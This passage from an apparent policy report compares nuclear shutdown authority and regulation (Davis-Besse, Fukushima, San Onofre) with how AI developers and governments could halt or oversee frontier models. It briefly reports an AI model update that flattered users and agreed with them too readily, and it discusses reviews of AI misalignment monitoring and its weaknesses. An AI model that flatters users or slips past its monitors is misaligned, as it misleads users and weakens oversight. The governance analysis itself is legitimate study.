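AI developers' published frameworks give the main decisions to senior people. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework assigns these decisions to the chief executive or a person he designates, and the board of directors can reverse them. Under Google DeepMind's framework, groups of senior staff review the response when a model approaches a dangerous level of ability. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 gave its chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" the final decision on whether safeguards were adequate.

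These arrangements suit decisions that take days or weeks, such as whether a model is safe enough to release. None of them names a person on duty who may stop a training run at night without asking, as a shift supervisor may shut down the plant. OpenAI's plan to clarify its "decision rights" for pausing suggests that its responders in July were unsure how far their authority went. AISI ended all its runs within an hour of an alert, which is closer to control-room practice.

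Giving on-duty staff this authority over a training run would be fairly cheap. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so a pause loses only the work done since the last copy and the time the computers sit idle. If a run used 20,000 processors at 2 dollars an hour each, a six-hour pause would waste 240,000 dollars, about a quarter of what the reactor in the earlier example loses in a day. The largest runs use many more processors, but a pause of a few hours would still cost only a small part of their total budget.

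Withdrawing a model from customers is a more serious step, because their own services may depend on it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The company said that some expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but it released the update anyway because the numerical tests and the reactions of trial users were good. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let such concerns block future launches, even when the numbers looked good.

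OpenAI's testers were in a similar position to an operator who thinks something is wrong but cannot say what. The IAEA advises operators who don't feel confident about a task after a briefing not to begin it, and to look for another option with their managers. The testers could express their doubts, but someone else decided how to respond.

Senior leaders ordered the larger pauses of 2026, at OpenAI in September and at Anthropic in November. So leaders can stop work, at least when the danger is already well known inside the company. The on-duty engineer's authority to stop matters more in the first few hours, before leaders have heard about the danger.

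### Protection for people who object

American nuclear law forbids licensees to punish employees for raising safety concerns, or for refusing to take part in a violation after telling the employer about it. Since January 2026, California has also protected safety staff at frontier AI developers when they report a catastrophic danger, and it requires the largest developers to let them report anonymously. Anthropic's 2025 policy promised anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation, and OpenAI's framework lets any employee raise a concern about violations.

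These rules mostly protect people who report problems, but the IAEA's no-blame rule also protects people who act on them. An engineer who reports a misbehaving agent may be protected under California law, though it is much less clear what would happen to one who stopped an expensive training run on a suspicion that proved wrong. Many employees of AI companies also own shares in their employer, so they would lose money if a halt lowered its value, while a reactor operator on a salary has less at stake.

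Two employees resigned instead in the autumn of 2026. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (MPR News, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on 8 September that he was leaving Anthropic over what he considered irresponsible development. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He gave up his equity in the company to leave.

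Anthropic's best-known reply came from Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. It is to the company's credit that a senior employee could agree in public with someone who had just resigned in protest. But Hubinger shared the worry while responsible for this research, and the company's work continued.

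David Robinson's complaint was closer to the nuclear comparison. He led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before resigning after three and a half years. *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026) summarizes his 3 October essay in *The Atlantic*, in which he argued that AI companies needed the rigour of nuclear plants and that OpenAI's rush between launches left too little room for care. He blamed culture rather than a missing rule, and made the same argument to NPR (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

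In Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026), OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. The article also reports that the company had delayed a model's release over safety concerns, so it did not always put the launch first.

Robinson mainly objected to OpenAI's policy of releasing models, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his objection that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. In OpenAI's defence, some problems appear only in real use. The nuclear industry also learned a great deal from its failures, though its operators don't run a reactor to find out whether its pipes will hold. Learning from failure is reasonable only while the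 failures are small enough to recover from.

Robinson and Coxon both knew first-hand how their companies worked, but they were giving their own judgements, and other insiders may disagree. Robinson may well be right that culture matters more than any single rule, since a supervisor with written authority to stop will not use it if colleagues treat every halt as a failure. But written rules can also change a culture. If a company promised in writing that staff would not suffer for a mistaken halt, and kept that promise the first time someone made one, staff would have a reason to believe it.

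OpenAI may find this harder to establish now. Bot Mutiny also mentions reports that the company had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. The dismissals have no reported connection to Robinson's departure, and leaking is different from stopping a run. But an engineer deciding at night whether to halt a run may not be certain that the company would treat the two differently.

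## What happens when the operator does not want to stop

A company can protect the engineers who stop a reactor, but its executives may still prefer to keep it running. EDF closed its suspect reactors in 2021 without being ordered to. In 2001, FirstEnergy, the owner of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, asked for more time before shutting down, and the NRC had to decide whether to force it to stop.

### The power to order a shutdown

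The NRC can issue orders that modify, suspend or revoke an operating licence. When public safety requires it, an order can take effect immediately, and the licensee must then obey first and argue at a hearing later. According to GAO, by 2004 the NRC had used an enforcement order to close an operating plant only once in its 28 years. It closed Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania in 1987 after finding control-room staff asleep on duty.

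One order in 28 years could mean that the threat usually works, since a licensee that expects an order can save face by stopping first. It could also mean that the NRC is reluctant to use its power. The events at Davis-Besse give some support to both interpretations.

Fines alone would not have been enough to make an operator stop. In 2004 the maximum fine was $120,000 per violation per day. When Davis-Besse closed for a typical 42-day refuelling, FirstEnergy spent about $23 million on replacement electricity, or nearly $550,000 a day. A company facing the maximum fine for one violation would have saved money by paying it and keeping the reactor running. A shutdown order removes that choice, because a company that defies one could lose its licence.

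### Seven weeks at Davis-Besse

The reactor at Davis-Besse sits in a steel vessel with a bolted lid about 15 centimetres thick. Metal tubes called nozzles pass through the lid and hold the machinery that moves the control rods. The cooling water contains boric acid, which helps control the chain reaction but can corrode the steel if it leaks out and stays wet.

In the spring of 2001, inspectors at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found large cracks running around several nozzles. Such a crack could let a nozzle snap off and cooling water pour out through the hole. The NRC and the industry identified 12 reactors, including Davis-Besse, that already had cracked nozzles or were especially likely to have them.

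| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3 August 2001 | The NRC asks licensees to inspect the most vulnerable reactors by 31 December, or to explain why they can safely wait |
| September 2001 | FirstEnergy proposes to wait until it shuts Davis-Besse for refuelling on 31 March 2002 |
| 21 November 2001 | NRC staff send the commissioners a draft order to close the reactor by 31 December |
| 28–30 November 2001 | FirstEnergy meets the NRC and offers to stop by 16 February |
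| 4 December 2001 | The NRC accepts |
| 16 February 2002 | FirstEnergy's deadline for shutting down the reactor |
| 7 March 2002 | FirstEnergy finds a cavity the size of a pineapple in the lid |
| March 2004 | The NRC allows the plant to restart |

NRC staff wrote in *Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station, Unit 1*, the covering letter for the draft order, that FirstEnergy had not given an adequate basis for running past 31 December and that a "potentially hazardous condition" existed. The letter was still plainly a draft, since it named a different plant in one place and gave the wrong year in another.

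GAO found that at the end of November the NRC told FirstEnergy that the order had gone to the commissioners, and asked whether the company could do anything to persuade the agency not to issue it. FirstEnergy made its offer the next day. William Travers, the NRC's executive director for operations, listed the company's commitments for the commissioners in *Issuance of Order Regarding Response to Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) Bulletin 2001-01*. Besides shutting the reactor down by 16 February and inspecting every nozzle, the company would run the reactor about 4°C cooler, do less maintenance on emergency equipment while it was running, and provide extra training and dedicated staff.

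One NRC official later described the measures as "window dressing", because running a few degrees cooler for seven weeks would hardly slow a crack. Staff thought one measure did matter, having an operator whose only job was to turn on emergency cooling if a nozzle broke. The NRC learned only after agreeing to the delay that FirstEnergy intended to give this task to someone with other duties.

When FirstEnergy opened the reactor, it found three cracked nozzles, about what the NRC's staff had predicted. It also removed some 900 pounds (400 kilograms) of boric acid from the lid and found the cavity, which the NRC had not predicted. Acid had eaten through the full thickness of the structural steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a centimetre thick kept the cooling water in, and it was never designed to hold back the pressure. The lining had bulged and showed signs of cracking.

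In 2004 the NRC made a preliminary estimate that the lid could have lasted another 2 to 13 months from 16 February. At the low end, it would have failed about two weeks after 31 March, when FirstEnergy had originally wanted to shut down. The estimate was uncertain, but the order that the NRC never issued may have done some good by bringing the shutdown forward.

### A limit that nobody had breached on paper

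The plant's technical specifications already required FirstEnergy to shut down within 36 hours if it found any leakage through the vessel or the other parts that hold in the cooling water. But nobody had found such a leak, and the plant had to be shut down to find one.

A second limit allowed one gallon a minute of leakage from unknown sources. The nozzle beside the cavity probably leaked about 0.025 gallons a minute, a fortieth of that. GAO lists several other signs. Total unexplained leakage was about 0.06 gallons a minute until 1998, and stayed between 0.15 and 0.25 even after the company repaired a faulty valve in 1999. Staff cleaned boric acid out of the building's air coolers 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001, though the coolers had seldom needed cleaning before. Radiation monitors clogged hundreds of times, and their filters contained rust.

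FirstEnergy treated the cleaning as routine maintenance. One of its officials said that in 2000 he had shown an NRC inspector a report with photographs of rust-coloured acid on the lid. The inspector did not remember it and said he would not have thought it significant at the time. The NRC rated the company a good performer, so it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions. For more than ten years, mainly to save money, FirstEnergy had also put off a modification that would have let its staff see the nozzles properly.

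By November 2001 the NRC strongly suspected a leak at Davis-Besse. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked nozzles and leaks, and a FirstEnergy manager agreed that Davis-Besse probably did too. The NRC still decided it needed direct proof before it could order a shutdown for breaching the leak limit. GAO called this a "Catch-22" because the proof was inside the reactor, which could be opened only after a shutdown.

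NRC staff therefore drafted the order on the broader ground that the plant might be hazardous. They had no guidance for such a decision, so they used the procedure for licence changes, which has five safety principles. They had concluded in mid-September that Davis-Besse met only one of them. GAO found no record of how the company's later offers changed that conclusion, and the NRC took a year to send FirstEnergy its reasons. GAO could not judge whether the decision was reasonable.

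### One chance in 200,000

The NRC also estimated the risk of waiting. It put the chance of a nozzle breaking and causing a serious leak at 1 in 50 a year. FirstEnergy supplied the chance that such a leak would damage the core, about 1 in 370. Multiplied together, these give

0.02 × 0.0027 = 0.000054 a year, or about 1 in 18,500.

For the seven extra weeks, the NRC's figure was about 1 in 200,000. (Dividing the annual figure by time alone gives nearer 1 in 140,000.)

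Even this estimate was higher than the NRC's guidance generally allowed. A permanent change to a licence should not add more than 1 in 100,000 a year to the risk, and the estimate was over five times that. The guideline for temporarily relaxing a technical specification was 1 in 2 million, and the seven-week figure was ten times that. NRC officials answered that the delay was short and that they had accepted much higher risks at other plants. Some said they had relied on the estimate, and another said he had ignored it.

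GAO's three consultants, all professors of engineering, thought the figure was too low because it left out corrosion, and so uncertain that its usefulness was questionable. French plants had already had trouble with this kind of corrosion, and an internal NRC memo of 1994 had recognized that a leaking nozzle could corrode the lid. The NRC had not treated the problem as urgent because it expected the damage to take at least six to nine years to threaten the lid's strength, an estimate that offered little reassurance seven years later.

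In 2005 the NRC finished its own retrospective analysis, which accounted for the corrosion and some defective emergency equipment. The agency estimated the added chance of core damage over the year before the shutdown at about 6 in 1,000, roughly 110 times the earlier annual figure.

The difference between the two risk estimates would have changed the decision on economic grounds alone. Suppose a core meltdown would cost 100 billion dollars and an extra six-week outage about 23 million. At a risk of 1 in 200,000, waiting has an expected accident cost of 500,000 dollars, so stopping early looks wasteful. If the later estimate is spread evenly over the year, running for seven weeks carries a risk of about 8 in 10,000, and the expected cost is about 80 million dollars. The right decision depended on the condition of the lid, which only FirstEnergy was in a position to check.

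### Was the NRC wrong to agree?

Meserve (2003), in *Report on NRC’s Regulation of Davis-Besse*, quotes five findings by the NRC's Inspector General, who investigates the agency from within, and answers each for the Commission. The most damaging was that the delay in closing the plant was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on FirstEnergy. Another was that the NRC seemed to have informally adopted an unreasonably high standard, requiring absolute proof of danger before it would close a plant.

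Richard Meserve, the NRC's chairman, called most of the findings "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". He wrote that the NRC had considered cost only once safety was assured, and that the relevant experts had agreed unanimously that no significant safety concern ruled out the extra weeks. The 31 December date was never absolute, because the NRC had invited licensees to justify a later one. The staff had also predicted the cracks correctly but did not know about the corrosion, and he thought it unfair to judge them as if they had.

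Meserve said that the NRC had to establish a leak to close a plant for breaching the leak limit, but not to close one because nobody could give reasonable assurance of safety. The draft order relied on the second ground. He was sure that the NRC would have issued it if FirstEnergy had not justified the later date. But the Inspector General reported that the official in charge, whose name was on the draft, said he had never intended to issue it because he lacked a regulatory basis. Meserve replied that no senior colleague remembered the official raising such doubts.

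Meserve is right that a decision should be judged by what people knew when they made it, and GAO found nothing in the records to support or refute the charge about money. His defence is weaker on why the staff knew so little, because much of the evidence of corrosion was at the plant and some was in the NRC's own inspection reports. He conceded that the staff should have recorded their reasons sooner and made sure they understood what FirstEnergy was offering, and he ordered changes.

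The Nuclear Regulatory Commission resisted the Government Accountability Office's advice to write specific guidance for shutdown decisions, saying its existing guidance was enough. A rule for when to stop is of limited use if the regulator has no set way to handle an operator who disagrees.

### What FirstEnergy had told the NRC

The NRC's other defence was that it has to rely heavily on licensees for complete and accurate information. Federal rules require them to provide it, and FirstEnergy had not. In January 2006 the company's nuclear subsidiary accepted a deferred prosecution agreement, under which the Justice Department would drop the criminal case if the subsidiary kept to the terms. The subsidiary agreed to pay 28 million dollars and admitted that employees had knowingly made false representations to the NRC while arguing that the reactor could run past 31 December.

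Prosecutors also charged two former employees and a contractor. Juries convicted the employees, who received probation and small fines, and acquitted the contractor. The NRC had separately imposed a $5.45 million fine, its largest at the time.

Together the company's penalties came to about 33 million dollars, more than a six-week outage would have cost in replacement electricity. But it faced them only because the cavity was so striking that people went back over the company's letters. If inspectors had found only a few cracked nozzles, probably nobody would have asked how well the company had inspected the lid in earlier years. With 23 million dollars at stake, the penalties would have made lying unprofitable only if the chance of discovery was above about 70 per cent.

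Most of the damage to the lid was already there by late 2001, so FirstEnergy would have gained much more by inspecting the lid properly in 1998 or 2000. The two-year shutdown cost it about 640 million dollars. The principle of prime responsibility was sound in this case, but the company ignored its duty to find out whether the reactor was safe and instead asked how long the NRC would let it run.

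### Who sees the evidence at an AI company

An AI regulator would start from a worse position than the NRC did. The NRC had two inspectors based at Davis-Besse and decades of knowledge about how acid corrodes steel. So far, outsiders have learned about a developer's unreleased models mostly from what the developer chose to show them.

In its *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment (aims at odds with people's intentions) was unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that monitoring and other barriers would probably limit much of the remaining harm. The public version left out some material, but Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed the internal version for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October 2026.

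Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe from its models was low as of July. They reached this view mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and gave much less weight to the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

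A reader of the public report could therefore have reached the same conclusion for the wrong reason. The reason matters because monitoring good enough to catch a model misbehaving may keep the next model safe too, whereas a model that is safe only because it can't do much harm gives no reassurance about a more capable one. The NRC made a similar mistake at Davis-Besse, where it was right about the cracks but wrong to think they were the main danger.

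The reviewers describe their work as fairly lightweight. They relied entirely on the internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication or remove any part of the review. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during the publication process. Anthropic deserves credit for allowing such a critical review to be published, but a regulator could not work on those terms.

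Anthropic later went further in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), announcing that a METR team now has access similar to an employee's and saying that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess. It argued that it could not publish everything because some details would help criminals or competitors. This is a fair argument for independent evaluators, who can check confidential information without publishing it.

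With greater access, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

The public still has to take a lot on trust. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that it had relied on evidence that was removed. Disclosing this is much better than omitting the evidence silently, but readers cannot check the reasoning.

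METR also cannot order Anthropic to do anything. If it had concluded that the risk was high, it could have told the company and, within limits, the public. This kind of access lets METR do the work of an inspector, but someone else would need the power to act on its findings when the company disagreed.

### When the state tried to run the response

The Fukushima accident shows that the state needs to be careful how it uses the extra control that Davis-Besse seems to justify. The running reactors had already shut down automatically, so nobody was arguing about whether to stop them. The remaining decisions were about how to cool the cores and relieve the pressure around them, and the people at the plant understood these far better than anyone in Tokyo.

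In unit 1, steam was building up inside the containment, the thick shell around the reactor. Opening a vent would release some radioactive gas but might prevent the shell from bursting. Shortly after midnight on 12 March 2011, Masao Yoshida, the plant's superintendent, told his staff to prepare to vent. The head office of the operator, TEPCO, approved, and by about 1.30 the government had agreed.

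Hours passed without any venting. The plant had no power, so workers had to reach the valves in darkness and high radiation, and TEPCO was also waiting for people nearby to leave. TEPCO explained little to ministers, who began to suspect it of stalling. At 6.50 the economy minister ordered TEPCO to vent, more than six hours after Yoshida had told his staff to prepare. Prime Minister Naoto Kan flew to the plant to press for venting. Workers set out for the valves soon after 9.00, and the pressure fell at about 14.30.

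The Japanese parliament's independent inquiry, which reported in 2012, found that Kan's visit had taken up the time of the people handling the emergency and confused the chain of command. It also criticized TEPCO, whose president had failed to tell the government clearly what the plant's operators intended. Kan intervened because he believed the company was hiding something or had lost control of the situation, and the company gave him little reason to think otherwise.

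The decision to use seawater caused worse confusion. Unit 1 had run out of fresh water by that afternoon, and Yoshida's staff prepared to pump in seawater, which would ruin the reactor but might cool it. The economy minister told TEPCO to go ahead, and pumping began at 19.04. Kan and his advisers did not know it had started and were still discussing whether seawater might restart the chain reaction. A TEPCO executive at the prime minister's office phoned Yoshida and told him to stop until Kan agreed.

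Head office supported the executive. Yoshida quietly told his staff to keep pumping regardless of what he said next. He then announced over the video link that they should stop, and they kept pumping.

Yoshida therefore made both decisions, and the approvals and orders from above mostly came after them or obstructed them. The order to stop the seawater came from an executive inside the operating organization who was trying to anticipate what the prime minister wanted, not from Kan himself. Later studies suggest that little of the water reached the core, so the dispute may have affected the fuel less than people thought at the time. Even so, a safety system should not depend on a superintendent deceiving his head office.

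The IAEA's 2015 report on the accident found that several Japanese bodies had shared the regulation of nuclear safety in the years before it, and that it was not fully clear which of them could issue binding instructions without delay. The regulator for power plants belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. According to the parliamentary inquiry, TEPCO and the regulators had both known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all its electricity, and the regulators had not made TEPCO act. The government was too forceful with TEPCO once the accident began, but it had been too timid in the years when it could have required the company to prepare.

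### What Japan changed

Japan's parliament replaced the old regulator in 2012 with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, an independent commission outside the economy ministry. In an emergency the prime minister can still give instructions to TEPCO and other operators, but not on matters that depend on the Authority's technical judgement about a plant's safety. Measures against severe accidents, which had been largely voluntary, became compulsory.

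The Authority can also apply new standards to old plants and order any plant that fails them to shut down. When Kyushu Electric fell behind in building a backup control facility against terrorist attacks at its Sendai plant, the Authority refused to extend the deadline. The company shut down the first reactor in March 2020, a day before the time ran out. The Authority held to its fixed date, which the NRC had not done in 2001, but its case was easier because anyone could see that the building was unfinished.

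An operator doesn't need permission to make a system safer, and this is the part of the arrangement most worth copying for AI. Suppose a developer wants to suspend a faulty model that a country's health service uses, and a minister's office asks it to wait a few more hours. The developer should warn the hospitals and may have to help them change over, but it should not have to wait for the minister. If it waits because it guesses that the minister would prefer that, the decision is still its own.

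A government order to stop an AI system is less likely to go wrong than the orders at Fukushima, where ministers intervened in how to cool a melting core with a poor understanding of the plant. A regulator needs less technical knowledge to order that an AI model be stopped than to direct its repair. It would do best to specify the result, such as no running copies with access to the internet, and leave the method to the developer. If it dictated the method, it might order a host to wipe machines that held the only record of what the agents had done.

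### The powers now before Congress

As of early December 2026, American law has no equivalent of the NRC for AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals before Congress. Each proposal would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act, as revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, discussion draft |
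|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval | The model meets government safety standards |
| Who tests the model | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Power to stop a model | The government can block it | The government can withhold approval | The Commerce Secretary can block release and issue emergency orders to halt |

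The FRONTIER Act has changed considerably since July. The July version, described in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state laws. Its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, has not formally joined the revision. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor. Its backers published an outline on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

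The bills assign the burden of proof differently. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer could not release a model without approval, so uncertainty would count against release. Hashim and colleagues write that this would in effect make the Trump administration's current practice law. Under the FRONTIER Act, a regulator that wanted to block a model would have no binding federal standard to cite. It might then be in the same position as the NRC in November 2001, with a strong suspicion, a confident company and no agreed measure of how much evidence was enough.

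This was also the main complaint about a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers and that Politico published in October. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the bill might make it legally harder than it is now to prevent a dangerous release. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who similarly thought that the draft set "an enormously high bar" for the government to block a model.

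Anthropic's Dario Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the bill better, but defended its wider record on regulation, including its support for California's AI safety law. Mowshowitz considered the draft stronger than the original FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. A high standard of evidence protects companies from arbitrary orders, but if that evidence is on the company's own computers, the company has little reason to look for it.

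The SAFE AI Act comes closest to dealing with this problem. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use as well as before release. A rule covering only releases would not have applied to OpenAI's July incident. The government could also require developers to limit how fast their models' abilities grow and to keep a stated level of human oversight.

Timing is the draft's biggest weakness. The Commerce Secretary would get the power to issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. If the evaluators are also delayed, then for the first year and a half the Secretary could stop a model but would have few independent ways of knowing when to do so.

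All three proposals also put the regulator inside a department that promotes industry, an arrangement Japan abandoned. The Commerce Department exists largely to promote American business, much as Japan's economy ministry promoted nuclear power while its own agency regulated it. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Commission did both jobs until Congress broke it up in 1974 and gave its regulatory work to the NRC. The Commerce Secretary also sits in the president's cabinet and might hear from an AI company's investors before hearing from an inspector. The department is a convenient place to start because it already has experts on testing AI. If Congress keeps the regulator there, it could at least give the regulator's head a fixed term and the power to order a halt without the Secretary's consent.

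A White House body called the SI Force has given leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. An auditor can discover that a company is misleading people, as FirstEnergy's employees misled the NRC, but someone else has to order a halt.

The European Union already has some of these powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, test the model itself, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the company's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, including for giving misleading information or refusing access. A company with a turnover of 50 billion euros could be fined 1.5 billion, a far more serious threat than the 120,000 dollars a day that FirstEnergy faced. However, the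 powers mainly cover models on the European market and may not cover a model that a developer uses only in its own research.

### Pressure on the nuclear regulator

A regulator with good information and clear powers can still be afraid to use those powers. AI companies have recently become part of this problem in the nuclear industry, because their data centres need a lot of electricity and several want to get it from reactors.

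In *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), a report for the AI Now Institute, which is often critical of large technology companies, Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf argue that AI's demand for power and talk of an AI race against China are helping to justify weaker nuclear regulation. Their examples include faster licensing and proposals to use AI to write safety documents. A language model can produce a safety case that looks complete, but people have to do the engineering analysis it depends on.

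President Trump's order of May 2025 is the clearest case of such pressure. It required the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and to reconsider the scientific basis of its radiation limits. The following month he dismissed one of the agency's five commissioners. The NRC's critics have a reasonable case that it had become slow and expensive, and a deadline need not make a review careless. France and South Korea have built reactors faster than the United States without obviously worse safety. But a regulator that has to justify every delay will find it harder to tell a company that the evidence isn't good enough yet. The NRC struggled to do that in 2001, even about a single inspection.

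The pressure could continue once these plants are running. Microsoft has agreed to buy the output of the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which its owner is bringing back into service. If the NRC wanted to close that reactor for an inspection, both companies would have reason to ask it to delay the shutdown, because the owner would lose revenue and Microsoft would have to find power for its data centres elsewhere.

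## Suppliers, cloud hosts and who pays for harm

FirstEnergy could have inspected its own reactor's lid, but a mistake that another company made years earlier is much harder for a licensee to find, especially in a computer program it has never seen. AI developers also depend on other companies' work. Many rent computers in buildings they don't control, and some hire outside firms to build their safety tests.

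### Knowing enough to judge the work

The IAEA's *GSR Part 2 Leadership and Management for Safety* covers how an organization with prime responsibility for safety should manage itself, including the work it buys. ONR, the British nuclear regulator, considers being an "intelligent customer" for that work part of a licensee's core safety capability. A licensee therefore can't dismiss its engineers and hire one contractor to supervise another.

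The people in this role need not be permanent employees. ONR accepts contractors who have gone through the licensee's induction and competence checks and who work under its arrangements and culture. By that standard, a developer could use a cloud company's engineer who worked every day in its security team to help assess its cloud host, but not a consultant who only sent a certificate once a year.

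Suppliers may refuse to show customers their trade secrets, so the IAEA also expects governments to give the regulator power to obtain suppliers' information and inspect their premises. An AI regulator with the same power could visit a data centre, or the firm that built a developer's tests. The developer would still have to supervise its suppliers, and the inspections would check that supervision.

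### The San Onofre steam generators

Southern California Edison (SCE) ran two reactors at San Onofre, on the coast between Los Angeles and San Diego. In 2010 and 2011 it fitted them with new steam generators from Mitsubishi Heavy Industries. In a steam generator, hot, radioactive water from the reactor flows through thousands of thin metal tubes and boils the cleaner water around them, making steam that drives the turbine.

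The NRC's own account is *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation* (Dapas, Dean and Tracy 2015). On 31 January 2012, one of Unit 3's steam generators began to leak, about a year after it went into service. The leak was small but grew quickly, and SCE shut the reactor down under the plant's procedures. SCE estimated the dose to a member of the public at one two-millionth of the annual limit. The NRC found that the operators had responded appropriately.

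SCE then found that more than 100 of Unit 3's tubes had worn badly from knocking against each other. Two tubes in Unit 2, which was already shut for scheduled work, had similar wear. Water and steam had flowed past the tubes fast enough to set them swinging, and the flow then added energy to the movement.

*Nuclear Regulatory Commission Inspection Report No. 99901030/2013-201, Notice of Nonconformance* (2013) traces the design error to a misunderstanding between two parts of Mitsubishi. One computer program calculated how fast the fluid would flow between the tubes, and another used that speed to predict vibration. The first program gave the speed in the wide gaps, but the second needed the speed in the narrow ones. The same flow moves about twice as fast through a gap half as wide. Mitsubishi's design engineers thought they already had the narrow-gap speed, so they did not convert it, and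 their vibration analysis used a speed that was too low.

Mitsubishi had written the first program in 1978 for tubes in a square pattern. Its research centre adapted the program for triangular patterns in 1992, and the company then used the wrong speeds in designs for five plants, including San Onofre. The other four did not develop the same vibration, so a customer who relied on their good record would not have discovered the error. An AI developer would make a similar mistake if it trusted a test because other companies had had no trouble with it.

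### What the NRC held against each company

The NRC cited SCE for failing to verify that the design was adequate. It rated the violation "white" (low to moderate safety significance) for Unit 3 and "green" (very low) for Unit 2, where no tube had leaked. The NRC (2013) also found that there had been opportunities to identify the error during the design. In 2004 an SCE executive had warned Mitsubishi that design flaws could lead to worn tubes, but SCE did not check the figures that would have revealed such a flaw.

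A licensee cannot repeat every calculation its suppliers make, so it has to choose which ones to check more closely. Dapas and colleagues identify two features of Mitsubishi's work that should have attracted attention. Mitsubishi used its own software, which no regulator had approved and the industry had not accepted as a standard. Its methods also lacked the usual safety margins and strict criteria for an acceptable result. Many tests of AI models probably have both features, so a developer that buys such tests should check them closely.

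Mitsubishi received a notice of nonconformance, which imposed no fine but required it to explain the error in writing within 30 days. The NRC accepted its explanation of the causes and most of its corrections. The requirements Mitsubishi had breached applied to it through its customers' contracts, but American law also directly requires suppliers to report serious defects to the NRC.

The NRC had not inspected Mitsubishi's work during design or manufacture. It had decided in 2003 that it could keep relying on licensees to supervise their suppliers. SCE had also replaced the generators without a licence amendment, under a rule that allows some changes without the NRC's prior approval. A former NRC official told the agency's Inspector General that an amendment might have exposed the flaw, according to Utility Dive. Dapas and colleagues considered the Inspector General's criticisms tangential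 to the technical cause.

Someone reading a licence application might have missed a mix-up between two programs. But the NRC relied on SCE, which made SCE's failure to check more serious. Dapas and colleagues report that the NRC planned trial inspections of suppliers' design work on major plant changes.

### Who closed San Onofre, and who paid

SCE decided both to shut the plant and to close it permanently, though the NRC had some authority over any restart. In March 2012 the NRC sent SCE a letter confirming what the company had promised to do before either reactor returned to power. In October SCE proposed running Unit 2 at no more than 70 per cent power for up to 150 days, then inspecting the tubes again.

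In May 2013 an NRC licensing board ruled that the agency's handling of the restart amounted to a licence amendment. The public can request a hearing on an amendment, so the ruling could delay the restart further. On 7 June SCE announced that it would retire both reactors. The NRC's commissioners later set the board's ruling aside because the closure had left nothing to decide.

The owners claimed 7.57 billion dollars from Mitsubishi. Their contract limited the company's liability to about 137 million, and in 2017 an international arbitration tribunal upheld the limit. It ordered Mitsubishi to pay about 125 million and the owners to pay 58 million of Mitsubishi's legal costs. That left the owners 67 million, less than 1 per cent of their claim. An industry insurer had also paid 400 million, but electricity customers and the owners bore most of the remaining cost.

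Cloud contracts commonly have a similar limit, often based on what the customer paid in the previous year. A developer that lost billions because of a host's mistake would probably recover very little, so it has a strong reason to check the host beforehand. But the host might lose less than preventing the mistake would have cost.

### Compensating people outside the plant

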